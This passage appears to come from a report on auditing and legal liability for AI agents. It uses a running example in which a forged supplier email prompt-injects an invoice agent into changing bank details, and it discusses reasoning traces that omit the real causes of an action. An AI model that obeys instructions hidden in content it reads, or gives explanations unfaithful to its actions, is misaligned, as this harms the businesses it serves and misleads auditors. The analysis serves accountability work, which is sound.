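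The largest practical obstacle is the need to rerun events. Exact reruns require the same model version, the same settings and a reproducible environment. If another company hosts the model, an investigator can only repeat the run many times and compare how often the harm occurs. With only an ordinary log and no reruns, Audita loses its advantage over language-model judges. On Who&When, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent in 40.8% of cases, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for the judges. All these results come from simulations and test problems, so it is unknown how the method would perform in a real accounts department.

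### The agent's own explanation

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and a log may include this text. The invoice agent might have written, "The supplier has told us about a new account, so I will update its record." An auditor could easily mistake this for a record of why the agent made the change.

A language model produces its reasoning the same way it produces other text, one word fragment after another, and nothing in that process guarantees that the reasoning mentions everything that affected the action. A phrase in the forged email might have made the model much more likely to change the account without appearing in its explanation. Reasoning written before an action can at least influence that action, because the model takes its own earlier text into account. An explanation requested weeks later had no influence on the action, and the model will construct it from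 whatever information it receives at that point, much as an outsider would.

Guda and colleagues explain that US law requires a lender that refuses credit to give reasons that accurately describe the factors it considered. If a manipulated value in a document changed the decision, the lender might send the applicant a notice with reasons that sound proper but did not produce the result.

One proposed check compares the factors behind a decision, as reconstructed from the log, with those that the lender's policy implies. This would catch a manipulation that pushed the outcome away from the policy, but not one that led to an outcome the policy allows. The forged email is the second kind of manipulation, because updating suppliers' accounts was part of the agent's job.

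Jenkins and colleagues add that explanations support legal compliance only if they are faithful to how the system behaved.

Rerunning the agent provides better evidence. Suppose the firm runs the agent 20 times with the forged email in its inbox and 20 times without it. If the agent changes the bank details in 19 of the first 20 runs and in none of the others, the email caused the change, regardless of the explanation in the log. The firm can then remove one sentence of the email at a time to find out which part had the effect. To do any of this, it must have saved the email, the agent's instructions and the model version.

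The written reasoning is still worth keeping because it may help an investigator find the right email. But the log should label it as text from the model and store it separately from facts that other components recorded, such as the tool call and the time of an approval.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Three articles of the AI Act cover logs, all for high-risk systems only. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page, the records are meant to identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system is on the market, and let the organisation that uses the system monitor its operation.

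The Act prescribes minimum log contents for only one group of systems, those that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record, according to appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* guide. A company could therefore build a log that serves the purposes in Article 12 and still be unable to check compliance with some of its own rules.

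Articles 19 and 26 cover how long to keep the logs:

| Article | Who has the duty | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The company that develops the system and puts it on the market | Build in automatic logging |
| 19 | The same company | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | The organisation that uses the system | Monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

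In both cases, the retention period must also suit the system's purpose, so six months may not be enough. Other laws can set a different period, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs with the records required by financial law. The words "under its control" matter when a supplier runs the system, because the customer may never receive any logs to keep.

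None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, set new starting dates. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that assess creditworthiness. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Guidance written before the amendment may give August 2026 as the date for the first group.

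A system already on the market on the date the rules start to apply to it is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. If it is intended for public authorities, the companies and authorities concerned have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A company could therefore avoid the logging rules for some time by launching early and changing little, although that would be difficult with agents because developers often replace their underlying models. The invoice agent probably isn't high-risk, so its log will depend on what the firm and the software company agree.

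### The privacy cost of a detailed log

A log detailed enough for the auditor to answer all five questions would contain a lot of personal information. For the invoice agent, it would include suppliers' emails, the names of employees who approved payments and the exact time of each approval. A manager could use the same data to rank employees by how fast they work.

Auditing an AI agent can conflict with protecting people's privacy, which Jenkins and colleagues call the traceability paradox. They report on a March 2026 workshop in Valencia where 30 experts discussed the security and privacy of AI agents. In their example, a medical agent can make catastrophic mistakes, so people need to be able to audit it, but its audit trail may contain intimate details about patients. An agent that monitors devices in a home also needs monitoring, and someone else with access to the resulting data might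 use it for another purpose.

Data protection law still applies to personal data that companies process under the AI Act, as Article 2(7) provides (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Companies therefore have to reconcile a duty to keep logs with a duty not to keep personal data longer than necessary. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* treats the six-month minimum as a "legal baseline" for planning how long to retain data. A company that keeps the logs for years will need a further justification, such as the time limit for bringing a claim.

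The workshop's suggestions include separate layers of logs, access that depends on a person's role, and shorter retention for routine data than for evidence of an incident. The invoice firm could put only the hash of each email in the chain and keep the email itself in an encrypted store. If it deleted the email after six months, the chain would remain intact. If the supplier or the software company later produced a copy, the firm could check whether it matched the hash. If nobody had a copy, the hash would not reveal the email's contents.

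Hashing is a poor way to hide short items such as account numbers, because someone can hash every possible number and look for a match. Adding a long random value before hashing prevents this if the value stays secret.

Nian and colleagues recognise the conflict but don't establish which of these techniques preserve enough evidence for an audit. Their proposition limits what any of them can achieve. If the firm deletes the approvers' names after six months, nobody can use the log to check whether an employee approved an older change of bank details.

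## Who pays when an agent causes harm

The log can show that an email led to a change of account and that 18 payments followed, but not who must bear the €8,640 loss. Normally whoever suffers a loss bears it, in this case the firm, unless they can show that someone else has a legal duty to compensate them. Four common legal routes lead to compensation. A fifth legal route, the regulatory penalty, punishes a company but usually pays the victim nothing.

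### What a claimant has to prove

| Route | Whom it reaches | What the claimant must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The other party to the contract | A promise, a breach of it and a resulting loss |
| Negligence | Anyone who owed the claimant a duty of care | The duty, a lack of care and a resulting loss |
| Liability for someone acting on one's behalf | An employer or principal | A wrong by the employee or agent, within the job or the authority given |
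| Product liability | The manufacturer and some others in the supply chain | A defect, a type of harm the law covers, and a link between them |
| Regulatory penalty | A company subject to the regulator's rules | Nothing, because the regulator brings the case |

A contract claim is the firm's easiest route if the software company made a specific promise. If the company had promised that its agent would ask before changing bank details, the firm would only have to show that the agent didn't ask. A promise to use "reasonable skill and care" is harder to enforce, because the firm must show what a careful company would have done. A contract also binds only the parties to it. The firm has contracts with the software company and the bank, but none with the model's developer.

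The developer can be liable for negligence, a form of fault liability that requires paying for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. But many legal systems treat money lost through injury or property damage differently from pure economic loss, which involves neither. English and German law allow negligence claims for pure economic loss only in limited situations, for instance when someone relies on a professional's advice. French law allows these claims more widely. The €8,640 is pure economic loss, since nobody was hurt and no property was damaged.

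If a clerk negligently pays the wrong account, English and American law hold the employer liable, however carefully it chose and trained the clerk. This is strict liability, a duty to pay for harm even if one took care to avoid it. Product liability is also strict, although the claimant must still prove a defect.

Penalties can be much larger than any of these claims. For most breaches of the EU AI Act by companies, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (smaller firms face the lower of the two). The money goes to the state, but a regulator's findings may still help a victim who sues later by supplying evidence the victim could not have gathered alone.

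### Why the agent cannot be the defendant

An AI agent cannot be a defendant because it is not a legal person, which is a human being or an organisation, such as a company, that can own property and owe duties. It also has no money, so a claimant who won a judgment against it would collect nothing.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is the early case on this point. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a traveller could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt applied after flying, and the airline refused the application.

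Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". In February 2024 the tribunal ruled that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It also found that the passenger, Jake Moffatt, was not at fault for trusting one part of the site over another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

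The essay *Who Owns the Agent?* concludes from *Moffatt v. Air Canada* that "if it acts on your website, it is your responsibility". That goes further than the ruling. Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which required proof that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that he had reasonably relied on the answer. The chatbot had only supplied information, so the tribunal did not decide who is responsible when an agent acts. The tribunal's decisions also don't bind courts.

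A German court reached a similar result in June 2026, when it held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. Google could not avoid liability by arguing that users can check the answers themselves (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). The court regarded the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

Legislators could make agents legal persons, as they did with companies. Clifford Chance's *Who is responsible for agentic AI* notes that this might create a clear defendant but could let the people behind the agent off too easily. Suppose the software company turned the invoice agent into a legal person and put €1,000 in its account. The firm would have an obvious party to sue and could collect at most €1,000. (Clifford Chance finds compulsory insurance or a pooled fund more promising.)

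### What agency law offers, and where the analogy breaks

If the agent is not a defendant, it might still count as somebody's representative, whose acts bind the person it works for. *Governing AI Agents* approaches this through two older bodies of thought. The economic theory of principal-agent problems explains why it is risky to have others act for you, and the common law of agency provides rules for dealing with those risks. Kolt uses them to identify four problems, all of which apply to the invoice agent:

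- **Information asymmetry.** The agent knows things its principal doesn't. A human agent has a duty to pass on relevant facts, so a clerk who had just changed a supplier's account should mention it before 18 payments go there.
- **Authority.** Instructions leave gaps. Kolt discusses a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months, without specifying which methods are acceptable. A human agent has to interpret such an instruction as the principal would reasonably want.
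- **Loyalty.** A human agent must put the principal's interests first. An AI agent works for the user, but its developer and deployer have shaped its behaviour and may have commercial interests of their own.
- **Delegation.** A human agent generally needs permission to appoint a sub-agent, and stays answerable to the principal for what the sub-agent does.

These rules are much more useful as a specification than as a basis for a liability claim. A software company could use them to build an agent that reports changed accounts and never hands work to a sub-agent without permission.

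One obstacle to applying agency law to AI agents is that the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* requires both sides to agree to the relationship, and software can't agree to anything. Kolt also doubts that the usual methods of controlling agents, which are incentives, monitoring and enforcement, will work on systems whose decisions nobody can interpret.

An employer's liability for an employee also requires that the employee committed a wrong. A clerk who changes a supplier's account because of a single email may be negligent, because the clerk has a duty to take care. Software has no legal duties, so strictly speaking it commits no wrong for which the employer could be liable. Under American law, liability also depends on whether the employee meant to serve the employer at all, a test that is awkward to apply to a program. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024),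 which Kolt cites, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose avoiding such questions by using objective standards. A court could then compare the agent's conduct with that of a reasonable clerk and hold the people behind the agent to that standard.

Even if courts accepted this, it would not get the firm its money back. The invoice agent acts for the firm, so agency law would mainly help outsiders with claims against the firm. For example, if the agent had sent a false accusation of fraud to the supplier's customers, the supplier could try to hold the firm responsible. The firm's own claim against the software company would still depend on contract or negligence.

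Kolt argues for new technical and legal infrastructure to support the principles of inclusivity, visibility and liability. Without this infrastructure, courts have to fit agents into rules written for people and products.

### Rules against blaming the AI

California no longer allows the argument that Air Canada tried. Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to the legal database Counsel Stack, added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

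The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted", which seems right. The section removes one defence without creating a new claim, so a claimant still has to prove negligence or find another legal basis for the claim. Defendants may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability and, according to the policy database AGORA, about the comparative fault of others. If the invoice case came before a Californian court, the software company could not argue that the agent had changed the bank details of its own accord, but it could still argue that the firm should have required approval for such changes.

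British regulators have relied on existing law. On 30 October 2026 the four members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which regulate competition and consumer protection, financial services, data protection, and communications, published a joint statement on personal AI agents. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) describes the regulators' work on such agents and how existing law applies to them, but does not make new law. On 16 November they sent ministers a DRCF letter (2026) setting out what they expect of firms that bring personal agents to market.

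Meta launched its agent Muse in the UK on 24 November, and the consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), published a statement the same day. According to the CMA (2026), suppliers will always know far more than their customers about an agent's limits and risks, and have a responsibility to act on those risks. The CMA says suppliers must explain what follows from giving an agent more access or autonomy. Their terms must match their marketing and contain no surprises about who is responsible if something goes wrong. After several weeks of talks with the regulator, Meta made its terms fairer to consumers.

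This is one of the few examples of a regulator influencing an agent's contract before anyone has reported a loss. But the protection covers only consumers, so a business that buys an invoice agent can't rely on it, even one with three employees and no lawyer.

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" when he spoke about agents at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. He argued that when a person tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), he added that audit trails had shown supposedly uncontrolled systems doing what someone had told them to do. Ferguson wants to use the FTC's existing powers and does not think it is time for new laws.

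As Brinsa points out, the remarks are not a legal rule, and no statute or court decision supports them. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, sees them as a de facto federal standard under which companies need unalterable logs of who authorised each task, and with which permissions and limits. Keeping such logs is sensible for a company that expects an investigation, but a single speech is weak support for a standard. The FTC is reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR over safety controls and agents that operated outside their test environments.

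Ferguson's earlier record suggests a limited view of developers' liability. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The FTC withdrew that order in December 2025. In his view, the provider of a tool with lawful and unlawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to break the law. On the day of his dissent, he supported a case against DoNotPay for deceiving customers about what its AI could do. This approach may therefore put developers at greater legal risk for exaggerating a model's safety than for selling a capable model honestly.

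Some laws also require intent, which is hard to find when an agent picks its own steps. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the law professor Paul Ohm testified to a Senate subcommittee about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law at issue in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. The Act applies to people who "intentionally access" a computer. If an agent breaks into a system that nobody meant it to enter, its developer caused the intrusion but may not have intended it. A ban on blaming the AI doesn't solve this problem, because the developer can still point out that an element of the offence is missing.

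### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 product liability rules and applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, whether on the customer's device or in the cloud. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially. The recitals treat a substantially modified product as newly marketed at the time of the change, so an agent launched earlier may come under the new rules after a major update.

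A claimant can often choose between several defendants. A software company that builds an agent on another company's model is the agent's manufacturer. The model's developer can also be liable, as a component manufacturer, if the model made the agent defective. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative is liable as well. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control takes on a manufacturer's liability. When two or more of them are liable for the same damage, the claimant can recover the full amount from any one and leave them to divide it. None of them can exclude this liability by contract.

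The Directive also helps claimants with evidence. Suppose an agent that tidies a family's computer deletes ten years of photographs. The family can't inspect the model or the deployer's log. But if the family presents enough facts to make its claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that its product was defective.

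The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. In very complex cases, if proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions, and it has several defences, including one for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time.

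The disclosure rule covers only evidence that the defendant has. A company that never recorded which files its agent deleted has nothing to withhold, so the presumption for withholding evidence may not apply. The family would then have to rely on one of the other presumptions. A company could therefore benefit from keeping a poor log if its agent is outside the AI Act's high-risk class, where Article 12 imposes no logging duty.

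The Directive's larger limitation is the range of losses it covers. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data. The Directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes.

| What the agent does | Does the Directive cover the loss? |
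|---|---|
| Turns off the heating, and a resident falls ill | Yes, as personal injury |
| Deletes a family's photographs | Yes, as destroyed private data |
| Deletes a firm's customer database | No, because the data are professional |
| Leaks a person's medical history | Not for the breach of privacy alone |
| Sends a consumer's €480 to a fraudster | No, because the loss is purely economic |
| Sends a firm's €8,640 to a fraudster | No |

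The invoice firm falls outside the Directive because it is not a natural person and because its loss is purely economic. The corrupted supplier record doesn't give it a claim, since the record was professional data. A consumer who lost money to the same trick would have no claim either. The Directive covers damage that agents do to bodies, homes and private files, but office agents mostly move money and information.

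The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped people claim for purely financial losses. It would have made it easier to obtain evidence and prove causation in fault-based claims under national law. The Commission has withdrawn the proposal, as AIhub notes in discussing what it sees as a retreat from regulation. Claims for purely financial loss therefore still depend on national rules, which differ between countries.

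### Dividing the €8,640

The fraudster owes the firm all of the money but has probably disappeared. That leaves five parties.

The supplier has done nothing wrong, and its genuine invoices are still unpaid. A payment to an impostor doesn't normally settle a debt, so the firm has to pay the supplier as well. A court might decide differently if careless security had let the fraudster write from the supplier's own mailbox, but in this case the email was forged from outside.

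Under EU payment law, a bank generally has to refund payments that its customer did not authorise. The 18 payments carried valid tokens from the finance manager, so the bank will argue that they were authorised, and it will probably succeed. The firm may have a better argument about the name on the account. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check before a transfer whether the payee's name matches the account number, and warn the payer if it doesn't. A bank has to refund money that went to the wrong account because it failed to do this.

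When an agent makes a payment, the bank's warning may reach only software. If the bank returned "name does not match" and the sub-agent carried on, the bank has met its duty and the loss stays with the firm. Business customers that submit payments in batches can also opt out of the name check.

The firm's most promising claim is against the software company, which connected the agent to the supplier records and knew that it could edit bank details without asking. But the company's contract probably contains disclaimers. Business software contracts commonly make the customer responsible for checking results, exclude indirect losses, and cap damages at the past year's fees. If the firm pays €200 a month, such a cap would be €2,400.

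Courts don't always enforce these terms. English law requires many exclusions in standard business contracts to be reasonable, and German courts also review standard terms between businesses. In many countries a company can't exclude liability for deliberate harm, and often it can't exclude liability for gross negligence either. There is a fair chance that a court would uphold a cap of one year's fees on liability for an ordinary mistake.

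The firm has no contract with the model's developer. If it sued in negligence, it would face the legal restrictions on recovering pure economic loss, and it would have to prove that a careful developer would have made the model resist this particular email. The software company could seek to recover its own loss from the developer, but their contract is likely to contain another liability cap.

The firm also made mistakes by setting no rule for changes of bank details and no limit on total payments. Courts in many countries reduce damages when the claimant's own carelessness contributed to the loss.

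Suppose a court considered the firm 50% responsible, the software company 40% and the developer 10%. These shares are invented, but they show how far the final payments can be from the degrees of fault:

| Party | Share of responsibility | Amount by share | Amount borne in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 50% | €4,320 | €6,240 |
| Software company | 40% | €3,456 | €2,400 |
| Model developer | 10% | €864 | €0 |
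| Bank | 0% | €0 | €0 |
| Supplier | 0% | €0 | €0 |

The cap saves the software company €1,056, and the developer's €864 is not worth pursuing, since an expert report on the model could easily cost more. The firm therefore bears 72% of the loss, although it is responsible for only half. It would also have to pay lawyers while it pursued the rest, so it may reasonably decide to sue nobody and bear the whole €8,640.

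### Developers or deployers

In this example the developer pays nothing, even though its model obeyed an instruction hidden in an email. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) sees essential gaps in liability for agents, "especially for AI model developers". Weil (2026) also finds current law inadequate in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, and proposes three changes to make AI companies answer for what their systems do.

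Developers are the hardest party to hold liable for financial losses, because they have no contract with most victims, their model is only one of several causes, and they hold the evidence about its weaknesses. This claim is weaker for physical harm in the EU, where the new Product Liability Directive lets an injured person sue the manufacturer of a defective component directly and get access to evidence.

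The think tank interface argues that responsibility should move to developers and others upstream as agents become more autonomous and users lose control. It compares this with the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which shifts liability from the person in the car to manufacturers or software developers once the vehicle reaches a certain level of autonomy. The comparison works best for an agent that one company builds, runs and updates, as a carmaker does with its cars. In the invoice case the developer supplied a general-purpose model and may not have known that anyone would let it edit bank details.

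The main argument for holding deployers responsible is that they choose the model, connect the tools, issue the credentials and decide when the agent must ask for approval. In Brinsa's example, an employee asks an agent that handles customer complaints for a draft reply, but the agent has access to customer records and outgoing email, and its workflow sends messages without confirmation. If it discloses private information, the harm comes from permissions and design choices that the model's developer did not make. The deployer is also easier for a victim to find, and it can bargain with the developer over who bears which losses.

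The cost of precautions supports the same conclusion in the invoice case. Suppose 20,000 firms use agents built on the same model, and each receives one emailed request a year to change a supplier's account. At the earlier estimate of €172.80 per request, the expected losses total about €3.5 million a year. A ten-minute call to the supplier for each request would prevent nearly all the fraud and cost €7.50 in wages, or €150,000 in total. The developer might spend millions on training and still have a model that misses some forgeries. A rule that makes deployers pay for the losses would encourage them to require the call.

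This works because bank details are a familiar target for fraud. The result changes if the weakness is in the model and deployers can't see it. Suppose a certain phrase makes the model ignore its instructions, and each of the 20,000 firms loses €100 a year as a result. The losses total €2 million a year, so a €500,000 repair would clearly be worthwhile. But a software company with 500 of these firms as customers would save them only €50,000 a year by paying for the repair, and it has no access to the model's training. Only the developer can make the repair, and liability gives it little reason to do so if contracts and the rules on economic loss shield it from all 20,000 claims.

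The deployer and the developer could share responsibility according to what each controlled. The deployer would answer for permissions, approvals and monitoring, and the developer for weaknesses in the model that it knew about or should have found. Most of the legal routes already allow this in principle. However, the deployer would need evidence of what the developer knew, which may be hard to get outside the Directive's disclosure rules.

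## Foreseeable harm and discoverable defects in liability law

A developer facing a claim over an agent will often argue that nobody could have known about the weakness. This argument can defeat a claim in negligence or under EU product liability law. Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the harm was reasonably foreseeable, which depends on what a careful person would have expected. In an EU product liability case, the manufacturer can use the development-risk defence, which requires it to prove that the science of the day could not have revealed the defect.

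### The boys and the paraffin lamp

In November 1958, Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended under a canvas tent, surrounded by paraffin warning lamps. Two boys, aged eight and ten, took one of the lamps into the tent. The lamp fell into the hole, the paraffin vapour exploded, and the younger boy fell in and was severely burned. The lower courts rejected his claim because nobody could have expected an explosion. The House of Lords allowed the claim in *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963). Burns are a foreseeable result of leaving paraffin lamps where children can play with them, and the judges did not require the workers to have foreseen exactly how the burns would happen.

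A year later the English Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in *Doughty v. Turner Manufacturing*. A worker had knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a vat of molten chemicals at about 800 °C. The heat caused a reaction in the cover that nobody in the industry knew about, and the liquid erupted over a man standing nearby. A splash from the falling cover was foreseeable and could also have burned him, but the court treated the eruption as a different kind of accident and rejected his claim.

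Courts usually follow *Hughes* and ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, but *Doughty* shows that the answer depends heavily on how broadly they describe it. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, imagines an agent that controls household appliances and turns on a stove while the resident is asleep, starting a fire that causes the resident burns and smoke inhalation. Suppose the agent had misread a calendar entry about "warming up" before a morning run. No developer would have anticipated that mistake. Under *Hughes* this shouldn't matter, because anyone who lets software control a stove can expect that an unattended stove might start a fire. The developer would rather describe the risk as an unprecedented error in interpreting a calendar. Abungu expects claimants in court to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to point to the particular chain of events.

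The same reasoning applies to the invoice agent. While tidying the firm's records, it might merge two suppliers with similar names and pay one for the other's work. The error arises in an unusual way, but every accounts department tries to avoid paying the wrong company. A negligence claim could still fail because the law restricts recovery for purely financial losses. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues that courts should extend the duty of care to some economic and emotional injuries when a large general-purpose model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. That extension might cover an agent that forged invoices, but probably not one that confused two suppliers.

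### When a defect counts as discoverable

Under the development-risk defence in Article 11 of the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer avoids liability if it proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This means knowledge at the time the product reached the market or entered service, or while it was under the manufacturer's control. A developer that keeps updating an agent therefore probably cannot rely only on what people knew at launch.

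According to the Directive's recitals, the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whatever the manufacturer itself knew. A developer is not excused because it missed a published paper or because its competitors were equally careless. The EU's Court of Justice had read the 1985 rules in much the same way in *Commission v. United Kingdom* (1997), but required that the knowledge be accessible. To illustrate accessibility, the court's adviser in that case, Advocate General Tesauro, contrasted research in an international English-language journal with research published in Chinese in a local journal in Manchuria. For an AI agent, accessible knowledge would include a published description of an attack but might not include a competitor's confidential test report.

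A manufacturer also can't rely on the defence just because it could not tell which products were dangerous. In *A v. National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had contracted hepatitis C from transfusions, some before any test could find the virus in donated blood. The English High Court rejected the defence because experts knew that blood could carry the infection. If courts treat agents the same way, the defence will rarely cover prompt injection, because developers know that an email can take over an agent, even if they can't predict which wording will work. The defence would be more useful for a type of failure that no researcher had yet described.

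The cost of finding a defect matters more in negligence than under Article 11. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong files once in every 100,000 tasks. By the rule of three, a developer needs about 300,000 test runs for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. At €0.10 a run, that costs €30,000, and few judges would excuse a developer for not spending it. If each run takes hours and costs €100, the total is €30 million. A small developer could reasonably refuse to pay that, which might defeat a negligence claim. Article 11 has no exception for expensive tests, although a court could decide that a defect "could be discovered" only if the search was practicable.

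The recitals also state that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This suggests that a developer can't escape liability just by showing that the behaviour was unexpected. But recitals only guide the interpretation of a directive, so a developer could still try to prove that the scientific knowledge of the time was not enough to discover the particular defect.

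Member states can exclude the defence. Under the 1985 rules, Finland and Luxembourg excluded it for all products, Spain for food and medicines, Germany and Hungary for medicines, and France for products made from the human body. The new Directive lets countries keep such exclusions if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. They can also add exclusions for specific categories of products if these are proportionate and serve the public interest. Someone injured by an agent with an undiscoverable defect might therefore be able to win compensation in Finland but not in Sweden.

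### Errors that nobody sees coming

Agents may make both tests harder to apply. *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) examines tools that advise a person, such as software that recommends a medical treatment. People buy these tools to find patterns that people can't see, so a doctor may be unable to tell whether a surprising recommendation is good or bad. Nobody is negligent if greater care could not have prevented the harm. Foreseeability limits liability partly because nobody can think through every consequence of an action. A tool designed to exceed the limits of human thought will also make errors outside those limits, so Selbst calls it "almost tautological" that its errors will be unforeseeable. Negligence law stops working if such errors become the norm.

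Selbst worries that AI may make injuries rarer but leave injured people without compensation. Suppose that doctors working alone injure 100 patients a year, and 50 of those patients can prove carelessness. When the doctors use an AI tool, only 40 patients are injured, but none of them can recover compensation if nobody could have foreseen the tool's errors. Courts normally adapt to a new technology by learning what careful use of it looks like. Selbst doubts that they can do so with AI unless laws require it to be interpretable and transparent, because companies keep their systems secret and change them quickly.

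These arguments concern tools whose users make the final decision. Reed and colleagues apply them to agents, which may act without a person making that decision. Office agents are in one respect an easier case than medical advice, because their mistakes can be easier to recognise. Once the supplier complains, for example, everyone can see that a payment to a fraudster was an error. Selbst's argument fits best where people can't recognise a mistake even when they examine it.

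Another difficulty is that knowledge and control may belong to different parties. Reed and colleagues report that Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, in *Locating fault for AI harms* (2025), argue that coherent accountability requires the responsible party to have both at once. In the earlier case of a phrase that makes a model ignore its instructions, the deployer may learn of the phrase from complaints that never reach the developer. Perhaps neither was careless. Article 11 handles this split better because the defendant's own knowledge is irrelevant, but only if the deployer's discovery is accessible to others.

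The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* limits a principal's liability for its own negligence to foreseeable harm. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt is unsure that this limit suits AI agents, whose behaviour is highly unpredictable and which outsiders can barely inspect. Another rule of agency law makes a principal's liability depend on control, and the article quotes the legal scholar Matthew Oliver's warning that operators could therefore escape liability "by failing to control the AI programs they operate".

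Kolt suggests asking instead who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. The answer would often be a large developer, whether or not it foresaw the accident. But removing the foreseeability limit does more for compensation than for prevention because, as Kolt notes, citing Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, deterring behaviour efficiently requires being able to predict it.

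### Is unpredictability itself foreseeable?

Developers know that their agents sometimes do unexpected things, and several scholars think this knowledge is enough to make the resulting harm foreseeable. Abungu argues that AI is opaque and unpredictable because of developers' "abstraction choices", not by nature. On this view, developers choose accuracy and efficiency over interpretability and predictability, then release agents to work without supervision, so they should not be able to use that unpredictability as a defence.

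American courts consider foreseeability at three stages: whether the defendant owed a duty of care, whether it breached that duty, and whether the breach was closely enough connected to the injury. Abungu would mainly change the duty stage, where a claim can fail before anyone examines how careful the developer was. Under this proposal, courts would accept as generally foreseeable that autonomous agents may injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. Claimants would still need to prove a lack of care and a sufficient connection to the injury. The proposal covers only physical and mental injury under American law, so it would not help the invoice firm.

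The claim that developers choose opacity is only partly convincing. No developer has a fully interpretable model that is as capable as an opaque one, so the alternative may be a much weaker agent or none at all. The argument works better for choices that companies clearly can make, such as whether an agent may control a stove without a timer.

If a category is as broad as "agents may cause harm", every accident is foreseeable and the test no longer limits liability. To avoid this, Abungu keeps detailed analysis of the facts at the later stages. In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane (2026) proposes more specific questions for courts, including whether unpredictable behaviour could cause serious harm in the given use and whether a person can override it. A court can answer both without knowing which error will occur. For the invoice agent, an unpredictable payment could be costly, and nobody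 can override it once the money has gone.

Liability could also depend on why the system failed, as *Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors* proposes. Such a rule would require developers to track where the parts of their workflows come from, and it might distinguish a failure caused by bad training data from one caused by a customer's document. However, investigators would first need to find the cause, which is often the hardest part.

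### What a company's own tests and logs prove

A claimant doesn't always have to argue about foreseeability in the abstract. In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a Californian court relied on the carmaker's internal cost-benefit analyses as evidence that it knew about the Pinto's dangerous fuel system. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose using an AI system's technical records in the same way. They look for evidence of three things:

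| What the court needs to establish | Where the evidence may be |
|---|---|
| Intent | The goals that developers built into the system |
| Foresight | Test results, risk scores and logged warnings |
| Care | Safeguards, and how easily people can get round them |

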